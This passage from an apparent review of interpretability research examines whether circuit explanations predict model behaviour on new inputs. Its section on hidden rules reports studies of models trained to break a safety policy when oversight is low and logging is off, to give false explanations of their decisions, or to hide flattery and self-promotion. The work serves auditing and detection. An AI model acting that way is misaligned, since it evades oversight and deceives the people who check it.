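It is also unclear whether the model normally uses both circuits. The search adjusts a set of connections until they solve the task, so it may assemble a solution that plays little part in the intact model. When the researchers removed the circuit with 1,158 connections, the rest of the model still contained 93 per cent of the other circuit but was only about 46 per cent accurate, so the other circuit evidently could not simply replace the one removed.

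Stricter tests ruled out some of the alternatives. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits selected only for choosing the right name with circuits selected to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. For the indirect object task, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6 per cent when they only had to choose the right name and 34 per cent when they had to match all the probabilities.

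### Different connections, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a more reassuring example, from a copying task in which a sequence of random words begins to repeat and the model has to continue the repetition. The words came from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the training data, and a control condition mixed the bands. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

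In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search with a new sample of words. These circuits looked specialised because they shared on average only 36.6 per cent of their combined connections, but circuits from the same band shared just 38.5 per cent.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers then added connections found in only one condition to those found in all five and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain in the condition where they had found the connections. A shared core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In those models, swapping internal states between bands also gave the expected answer at least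 94 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the model copies rare and common words in the same way, but the choice of circuit still affected some predictions. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words were 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

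The results also depend on how researchers run the circuit. An attention head can feed many later components, and a circuit may include only a few of those connections. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected, while *source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected connection. For the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level than edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

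The extra accuracy came from connections outside the proposed explanation. Source-level evaluation can also make two rival circuits seem equally good if they have the same heads but different connections, because it runs nearly the same network both times.

To check whether these tests can detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small models as a positive control. In these models, the opening symbol determines whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Disabling the later attention heads impaired only copying, and disabling the later MLPs impaired only recall. In the six models that passed this check, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and on average slightly reduced accuracy. The transfer test can therefore detect a difference this large, though it might miss a subtler one in a pretrained model.

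### When rival circuits are not interchangeable

In other cases, circuits that look different also behave differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices analysts must make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published work. The 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit gave very different results, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections.

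Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given how often each was right. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections and did little better than guessing, but agreement beyond chance was just as low among the largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time. The largest circuits tended to make their mistakes on different prompts, so two circuits with the same average score could make opposite predictions about a particular sentence.

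Transfer to new questions can also be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent on the original questions and 24 per cent on new ones. But replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

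Having several candidate circuits is therefore a serious problem if they disagree on the inputs we care about, and harmless otherwise. We can't tell whether they disagree by comparing their connections. The first two circuits that Chen and colleagues found shared about 4 per cent of their combined connections, as did the median pair in Mahale's study. But Chen's two circuits both chose the right name on every prompt, while Mahale's tended to go wrong on different prompts.

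### One mechanism, several correct descriptions

There may be no single right explanation. The neuron that adds its inputs can serve as an AND gate or an OR gate depending on the threshold we choose, and each reading is a correct but partial description of the sum. Many of the 45,000 interpretations of the XOR network could be related in this way. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. They tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. But they also counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

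Extrapolation can distinguish rival explanations from different descriptions of the same computation. Two complete and correct descriptions of a computation must give the same output for every input, so if two explanations make different predictions about a new prompt, at least one is wrong or incomplete.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test their method, they built networks that each use one of six algorithms to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy hardly distinguished them, but the similarity between their internal states did. On a scale from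 0 to 1, the sorting networks scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other and only 0.01 when compared with the counting networks.

Researchers can also make claims that do not require a unique explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. They define a quantity D*, which measures how much evidence each experiment provides, on average, against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. To keep the risk of a false claim below α, researchers need on average at least

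log(1/α) / D*

experiments. For a 5 per cent risk and a D* of 0.01, that is about 300. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to carry the answer. Several different sets could satisfy such a claim, so establishing it doesn't require choosing between them.

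In the example with a and b, D* is zero for any claim about a alone if researchers only observe inputs where x₁ and x₂ are equal. Patching x₁ by itself would reveal a, which is an advantage of working inside the network. But researchers can also miss things when patching, such as the dormant unit h₂ in the earlier two-unit network.

A researcher with several candidate circuits can compare their predictions on a new prompt before running the full model. If the predictions differ, the model's answer will count against some of the circuits. If they agree, the circuits may still all be wrong, because every search could have left out the same component if it was inactive on the old inputs.

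## Do internal features predict new behaviour better than behavioural measures?

A circuit that predicts a model's behaviour on new prompts supports the extrapolation claim only if its predictions are more accurate than those made without looking inside the model. For a language model, the easiest way to make such a comparison prediction is to use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Confidence is a behavioural measure because it can be read from the output alone.

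Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in detail. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, on five tasks:

- *IOI*: output the name that occurs once in a sentence.
- *PriceTag*: say whether an item's price lies between two others.
- *RAVEL*: name the country in which a city lies.
- *MMLU*: answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
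- *UnlearnHP*: follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

For each task they made the prompts harder in two ways, for example with a new currency sign, typos, Chinese names or an extra multiple-choice option reading "The correct answer is A". They aimed to predict whether each of the model's answers was right.

### Two ways to use a known mechanism

Both their methods start from an algorithm that researchers had already found for the task. In IOI, the model computes whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. Huang and colleagues used prompts the model answered correctly to search for the part of its internal state that holds the position.

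*Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the model has computed this variable on a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt contains Chinese names and the model answers with the first one.

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its state that should hold "first".
2. Take an old prompt that the model answered correctly, in which Ann is the first name and Joe the second.
3. Run the model on the old prompt, replacing the same part of its state with the saved one.
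4. Check whether the model answers "Ann", as it should if the saved part holds "first".
5. Repeat with other old prompts.

The score is the proportion of swaps that give the expected answer, which is effectively an interchange intervention accuracy for one new prompt. A high score predicts that the model's answer to that prompt is right. The idea is that if the model reached its answer in the usual way, it will have a usable value in the usual place.

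*Value probing* avoids the repeated runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on old prompts to read "first" or "second" from the same part of the state. On a new prompt, they take the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. If the state lies close to the boundary between the two values, this probability is low, and they predict an error.

They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking).

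### Results on ten shifts

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. The table gives the results for the new currency sign. The two correctness probes are classifiers trained on the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Change | Best confidence score | Correctness probe, last word of prompt | Correctness probe, mechanism's variables | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
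|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |

On ordinary dollar prices, the probe on the last word scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but with the new currency sign the probe did no better than confidence. Moving it to the mechanism's variables helped only a little, so most of the gain with the new sign came from testing what those variables do rather than just reading them.

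Confidence sometimes predicted behaviour about as well as internal features did, or better. On longer Harry Potter passages, it scored 0.931 against 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. The two were close when the RAVEL prompt was in another language (0.908 and 0.939). On MMLU questions with relabelled options, the best confidence score was 0.761 and value probing scored 0.777.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also depended on how much harder the prompts became. In one test, the RAVEL prompts began with two example cities from a single country. Vietnamese examples barely affected the model's accuracy, and both methods scored 0.93. Surinamese examples cut the model's accuracy from 90 to 72 per cent, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate,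 so their average gain is probably larger than it would be for milder changes.

The advantage was largest on the symbolic tasks, IOI and PriceTag. With Chinese names in IOI, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and confidence 0.767. Researchers know the main steps by which the model solves these tasks, so checking those steps covers most of what can go wrong. In MMLU, the known mechanism only tracks which option the model has chosen, and that option can be wrong even when the model has settled firmly on it. The form of the answer also matters, because confidence works well when the answer is a single letter, but in PriceTag the model writes free text, and it is hard to assign one probability to all the ways of saying yes.

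A variable can also have a strong causal effect and still be a poor predictor. Some representations in early layers passed nearly all the swap tests but were poor predictors of whether the final answer would be right. The researchers suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it reaches the right answer.

### Sums in digits and in words

The arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues gives a less favourable comparison. They found that models usually fail on a sum written in words if the units most important for sums written in digits contribute little. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared these units' contribution with output entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each measure accounted for.

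| Sums written in | Circuit's contribution | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy did about as well as the circuit in English and much better in the other two languages, and using it doesn't require finding a circuit. The circuit still added some information in all three languages after the researchers accounted for entropy, another confidence measure and two correctness probes. The circuit also did at least as well as the probes, which needed 2,000 sums labelled right or wrong.

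The result depended on finding the circuit where the model succeeds. When the researchers located it using only sums in digits that the model got wrong, its contribution no longer predicted success in words. (There were also fewer of these sums, 400 against 1,600 correct ones, which may have made that circuit less reliable.)

### Monitoring and predicting in advance

Monitoring uses measurements taken while the system processes the new case, whereas prediction in advance uses only the new case and what was known before the system processed it. For example, a mechanic who hears an engine knocking on a hill may realise that it is about to stall, which is monitoring. Predicting in advance would mean knowing from the engine's design, before anyone drives it, that it will stall on steep hills.

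Counterfactual simulation is monitoring, because the researchers run the model on the new prompt, extract part of its state and judge an answer it has already given. De Varda and colleagues also run the model on each new sum before measuring the circuit's contribution. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, knew that their bracket circuit relied on an average, so they predicted in advance that very long nested lists would cause it to make errors.

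Confidence and entropy are also forms of monitoring, so these comparisons are fair. Huang and colleagues provide good evidence that when a known mechanism is at work on a new input, the model's answer is more likely to be right. But their methods have to run the model on an input to tell whether the mechanism is at work. The methods are still useful for catching doubtful answers before anyone acts on them, but they are less useful for finding a hidden trigger, because someone would first have to try a prompt that contains it.

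Both studies also predict only whether the model will answer correctly, not what it will do if it answers incorrectly. This hardly matters in IOI, where the wrong answer is usually the other name. But if a model is about to fail at writing secure code, we would like to know whether it will produce a program that doesn't run or one with a vulnerability.

### Ranking image classifiers

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, predict the overall accuracy of image classifiers in advance, but not their individual answers. Their main test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from seven categories, such as dogs and guitars. They trained 48 classifiers, combining four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. They trained each classifier on three of the picture styles and tried to predict how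 the classifiers would rank by accuracy on the fourth.

For each class and each training style, they ablated units one at a time and kept those that most affected the classifier's score for that class. They then compared these circuits as graphs. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The circuit alignment score is

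CAS = average of Sᵢᵢ − average of Sᵢⱼ for i ≠ j.

The score is high if a classifier recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and cartoons, but recognises dogs and horses in different ways. For example, if same-class similarities average 0.8 and different-class similarities average 0.3, the score is 0.5.

The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on comparing activations. For the extrapolation claim, the more relevant comparison is with ordinary accuracy on unused pictures in the training styles, which had a correlation of 0.73. The circuit score also had a higher correlation than ordinary accuracy on two larger sets of pictures (0.82 against 0.68, and 0.79 against 0.62).

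The score needs no pictures in the new style, labelled or unlabelled. But Banerjee and colleagues' description of it as a prediction from "weights alone" is misleading, because to find the circuits they insert small extra modules into the network, train them on labelled pictures and then run the network on more pictures. They also need several training styles. With only one, they cannot compare across styles, and the correlations fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

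They prove that the ranking becomes more reliable as the number of styles grows. If M styles are drawn at random, the probability of putting two classifiers in the wrong order is at most

σ² / (Mm²),

where m is the average difference between their scores over all possible styles, and σ² is the variance of that difference from one style to another. This guarantee concerns the ranking by average circuit score. To turn it into a guarantee about accuracy, they assume monotonicity, meaning that whenever one classifier is more accurate than another across styles, its average circuit score is also higher.

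They test this assumption but do not prove it. They argue that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have stable and distinct circuits, but no real classifier meets that condition. The main evidence is the correlation of 0.88, which suggests that the assumption holds only approximately. The guarantee also requires styles to be random draws from one population, which is hard to justify when only three are available and the next could be unlike any of them.

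The study is good evidence that internal measurements can improve predictions, but it does not test whether an explanation of the circuits would, because calculating the score does not require knowing what any of these circuits computes.

### Predicting hidden rules

Internal evidence might help most in identifying goals, since different goals can fit the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge code, which might learn to report either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would think.

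In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal evidence helps tell such rules apart. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, each by its own hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The rule might be to do so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

Each investigator was a language model that was given ten of a model's decisions and predicted the other 90 in a set of 100. Some investigators also received the output of one interpretability tool, applied only to the ten known cases. All investigators therefore had the same behavioural evidence, and none had tool output from the cases they were predicting.

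The researchers also varied whether the models explained their decisions truthfully. Some had learned to state their real rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently stated a false rule, such as one about the user's authorisation. When a model's explanations were true, asking it worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

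The researchers' analysis suggests that the sensitivity measures did better because they reflected which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. Circuit tracing may also have been at a disadvantage because it relied on features learned from the original model, before training added the hidden rules.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, X the new input, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. The best possible accuracy with W exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

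√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what the rest already provides. If I is 0.005 nats, for example, the gain cannot exceed five percentage points. If behaviour already reveals the rule, I is zero and so is the gain.

These models follow simple rules that use at most four facts, and the 90 new cases have the same format as the ten known ones. A tool that doesn't help under these conditions seems unlikely to help under harder ones. But the new cases were chosen at random, so the ten known decisions were often informative about the other 90. The experiment is weaker evidence about situations where different rules agree on every observed case, which is where internal evidence can help most.

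*AuditBench* (2026) tested tools for finding unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or self-promotion, that a model has been trained to hide. Tools that read activations raised an auditing agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models and made little difference on another. The best tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did better.

### Behaviour nobody planted

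Results on artificially hidden rules may not carry over to behaviour that arises on its own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected odd responses that models gave to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

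A second language model read the original conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

The tools usually detected both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they almost never linked the two. One tool's descriptions included a causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Woodward would expect this, since a list of what is active gives only correlations.

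Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictor from patching activations, because patching could come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This rule keeps monitoring out of the test, but it also excludes circuit explanations, which depend on patching. A researcher could patch the model on the original prompt alone, use the results to explain the behaviour, and then predict the effect of an edit without running the edited prompt. The experiment did not test how well such advance predictions would work.

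### Goals and values

Predictions of an agent's goals from behaviour alone can be hard to improve on, at least in simple settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, where training had not determined which one it should choose, and recorded which it reached first.

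They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

A score difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest. An internal method would have to beat this figure to justify the extra work. The mazes were new to the agents, but the scores came from other mazes of the same kind, so the test mazes were not very new to the behavioural fit.

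In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations predicted the effects of training better than text did. They trained language models to follow one value at a time, such as honesty, and measured how this affected their adherence to 65 others. They tried to predict these effects before training from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values correlated only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing the text of example responses worked better, and comparing the model's activations while it gave responses for and against each value worked best, with a correlation of 0.45.

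The researchers predicted in advance what a model would do, not only whether it would be right. However, they used activations averaged over many responses and did not trace any circuits. They also predicted the effects of changing the weights, whereas a circuit explanation is supposed to predict what a model with fixed weights will do.

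## What further premises would make the extrapolation sound?

For a model with fixed weights, the inference from a circuit to a new input has this form:

1. The circuit explanation matches the model on the tested inputs and under the tested interventions.
2. The new input lies within the explanation's domain of invariance, so the circuit's parts still behave as described.
3. Nothing outside the circuit alters the result on the new input.
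4. Therefore the explanation correctly predicts the model's output on the new input.

This argument is valid. As before, let f(x) = C(x) + R(x), with C for the circuit and R for everything else. Let Ĉ be the explanation's formula for C, and let R₀ be the constant that replaced R during ablation. Premise 1 then amounts to f(x) = Ĉ(x) + R₀ for every tested x. For a new input x′, premise 2 amounts to C(x′) = Ĉ(x′), and premise 3 to R(x′) = R₀. It follows that

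f(x′) = Ĉ(x′) + R₀,

which is the prediction. Premises 2 and 3 do all the deductive work, while premise 1 is evidence that the explanation describes this model at all. Either of the other two can fail alone. In the earlier two-unit network, premise 3 is false for the input 12, because h₂ becomes active. In the network whose output levels off at 15, premise 2 is false for the input 20.

Woodward and the mechanists mostly help with premise 1. Researchers can use Woodward's conditions to decide which patches are evidence of a cause, and Craver's mutual manipulability test to decide which components belong in the circuit. Woodward also defines the domain of invariance that premise 2 mentions, but leaves finding its boundaries to further research. Machamer and colleagues claim only that a mechanism works the same way under the same conditions. Neither account gives a reason to believe premise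 2 or 3 about a particular new prompt.

### Comparing mechanisms where they are likely to differ

Biologists face a similar gap when they use animals to predict what a substance will do to people. To extrapolate from rats to humans, they need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if they have studied humans closely enough to know that, they may no longer need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews Steel's book with language models in mind.

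Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a schematic version. Suppose X causes Y in one population by way of Z, and we want to know whether X causes Y in another. We could check that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y, but those checks would answer the question without any evidence from the first population. The same problem arises with circuits. A researcher can check premises 2 and 3 for a new prompt by running the model and inspecting every component, but running the model also produces the answer that the circuit was supposed to predict.

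Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where important differences are likely, preferably late stages through which any effect must pass.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould on spoiled food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but the experiments Steel discusses did not find this in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Deliberately exposing people to aflatoxins in a trial would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice neutralised the dangerous product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells the product attached to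 DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide to humans.

This strategy is harder to apply to a transformer, because an effect can travel along the residual stream and bypass any particular head. The only stage every effect must pass through is the residual stream after the last layer, and anyone who can read that stage can calculate the model's answer from it.

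Khosrowi raises a further difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of extrapolation. In *attributive* extrapolation, such as the aflatoxin case, the suspected cause and effect have both already occurred, and the question is whether one produced the other. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody has yet intervened in the new population, so there may be no late stage to compare. Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing is unlikely to help economists with predictive extrapolation if they rely on the quantitative observational data they prefer, and suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence.

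Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation compares new and familiar prompts at a single stage of the mechanism, much as Steel recommends. But it is a form of monitoring, so it does not predict in advance either.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can try almost any prompt harmlessly and cheaply, though there are too many possible prompts to try them all. They could sample a new kind of prompt, such as those in which both names repeat, and check where the S-inhibition heads attend. If the heads behave as expected, the researchers could extrapolate to other prompts of that kind. This avoids the circle because most of the prompts remain untried, but it assumes that prompts of one kind are alike in the relevant ways. The IOI circuit's failures on prompts about kisses and necklaces suggest that even prompts from a single set of templates may differ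 in those ways.

### What two settings must share

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a theory of when a causal effect measured in one setting can be calculated for another. They call this *transportability*. The method begins with a causal diagram that covers both settings, on which researchers mark every variable whose causes or distribution might differ between them. Suppose that once we set X and know the value of some other variables Z, none of the marked differences has any further bearing on Y. If X does not itself affect Z, then

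P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where the sum runs over the values z. Here P refers to the old setting, P\* to the new one, and "do(x)" means that an intervention sets X to x. In words, we measure the effect separately for each value of Z in the old setting, then average the results using the proportions found in the new one.

Khosrowi considers a case of this kind, in which smaller classes improve test scores by an amount that depends on the quality of the teachers. Suppose that in district A smaller classes add 6 points under strong teachers and 2 points under weak ones. If three quarters of A's teachers are strong, the average gain is 5 points. If only a quarter are strong in district B, the predicted gain there is

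0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 points.

This calculation is correct only if the gain under each type of teacher is the same in both districts, the districts do not differ in anything else that changes the effect, and A's experiment included every type of teacher found in B. Khosrowi thinks that the first two assumptions often lead back into the circle. For example, extra tuition might help pupils in one district but harm them in another where classmates look down on those who need it. To find out, we would need to study the second district closely.

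A frozen network avoids part of this problem. Khosrowi, following Steel, distinguishes differences in the values of variables, in the strength of the relations between them, and in which variables affect which others. In the complete network, the relations are the same for every input, so only the values can differ. Researchers lose this advantage when they summarise the network as a circuit, because a change in an omitted unit can look like a change in the relations inside the circuit.

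The requirement that every relevant value has occurred before is harder to meet. In the two-unit network, Z has to include h₂, which is 0 on every old input and 2 on the input 12. The old runs contain no measurement of y with h₂ at 2, so one term in the sum is missing. A researcher could supply it by patching h₂ to 2 on an old input, which would show that the output rises by 10. But the researcher would first have to suspect that h₂ might matter. Transportability is therefore most useful when familiar circumstances become more or less common. When the circumstances are new, it can also show which measurement is missing, but only if the diagram includes the right variable.

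### Proofs that cover every input

A proof that covers every possible input leaves nothing to extrapolate to. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to try them all, and the models got 99.92 per cent right on average.

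The researchers found that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without testing every sequence. One step relies on the model only averaging information and adding it up. Take the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25. If the model is right on every sequence that ends in 25, contains 40 and uses at most one of the numbers 12 and 7, it must also be right on the original. A computer therefore has to check only these simpler sequences, and each check covers many others.

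| Proof | Use of the explanation | Approximate calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | Some | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking even those one by one | Nearly all | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every sequence, but it leaves up to 4.7 per cent of sequences, or about 790,000, unaccounted for. The third takes even less computation but proves a much weaker bound, because the explanation is only approximately true of the models. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that the explanation fitted more closely.

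The proofs by Gross and colleagues bear on premise 3 because they assign the unexplained parts of a model the worst values possible anywhere in the input space, rather than the average or sampled values used in an ordinary ablation. For the two-unit network with inputs from 0 to 20, this method would allow h₂ to take any value up to 10. The researcher could then prove only that y lies between h₁ and h₁ + 50, and would not mistake y = h₁ for a general rule.

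This caution becomes very costly as networks grow, because small errors could in principle all push in the same direction. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* had extended the method to small networks trained on a kind of abstract algebra, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies it to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The explanation comes from a crosscoder, which describes activations at many layers with one shared set of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

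εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an earlier error and tₗ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and about 410 after twelve. The actual errors might mostly cancel, but the proof cannot assume this. The researchers obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

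One possible remedy is to estimate the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks with random weights and lists trained networks among the open problems. Such an estimate would describe average behaviour, so it would give weaker support to a prediction about one unusual input.

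Another is to prove something about a small region around each tested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then searches the region for any input on which their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If it proves that none exists, the circuit agrees with the model within that tolerance on every input in the region, tested or not. They can also prove that the circuit still matches the model on chosen inputs when the excluded components are set to any values they could take on inputs from the region. Within these limits, the proofs provide what premises 2 and 3 require. Hadad and colleagues worked with image classifiers, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods still run only on small models.

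For language models, the regions have so far been too small to contain a different sentence. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that attention heads in GPT-2 small would keep attending most to the same token when the numbers representing each token changed slightly. On 60 IOI prompts, they succeeded every time for one duplicate token head when each number could change by up to 0.0005, but only once for another head in the same class. Neither head passed at 0.002. By their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of what it takes to turn one token into its nearest neighbour. So the proofs reveal a difference between two heads that had seemed alike, but they do not cover replacing a single word, let alone adding "Mary was happy".

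### Guarantees from sampling

Statistical guarantees apply to larger models, but they concern narrower claims than their names might suggest. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit would stay the same if the set of examples used to find it changed slightly. They delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a proportion τ of the searches. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the certified components remain in the circuit after any r additions, removals or replacements, where

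r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

In the main experiments on images, τ was 0.95 and p was 0.6, which gives 1.17 and so an r of 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to any one picture, with 99.9 per cent confidence. With larger sets of examples, r reached as high as 59. These results support premise 1 by showing that the circuit does not depend on a few chance examples, but they guarantee nothing about how it will perform on new inputs.

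Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on inputs unlike those used to find them. The table gives accuracy for an image classifier on some of these inputs, and for GPT-2 small on a harder version of the indirect object task.

| New inputs | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find hard) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
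| ImageNet-C (noisy or blurred pictures) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Harder IOI prompts | 79% | 85% | 91% |

The researchers conclude that certified circuits generalise better, and the circuits do identify the right category more often. But they predict the full model's behaviour very poorly. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right and the model is wrong on at least 87 per cent of pictures. The scoring partly explains this. Each circuit belongs to one category, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on pictures from that category, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. Removing the rest of the network also removes whatever caused the full model's errors, so premise 3 is false for most of these pictures.

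Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, does measure agreement with the full model. The researcher first specifies which inputs and interventions a claim is about and how often each occurs. The method then estimates the average score over that population, together with a margin of error. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the number of tests n is fixed beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

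√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

For 95 per cent confidence and an error of at most 0.05, this requires 738 tests. The simple formula becomes unreliable if researchers check their results as they go and stop once the results look good, as they often do, so Asiaee also supplies margins that remain valid however often someone checks. With the sharper of these margins, 357 tests were enough to establish that restoring 13 heads recovers, on average, at least 95 per cent of GPT-2 small's normal performance on IOI prompts. The method also lets researchers test suspected failures more heavily and then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original population.

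The guarantee holds only for the population the researcher specified. In one test, Asiaee compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. They agreed 99 per cent of the time when each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image. Raising that chance to 50 per cent, with the same two classifiers and the same images, reduced agreement to 69 per cent.

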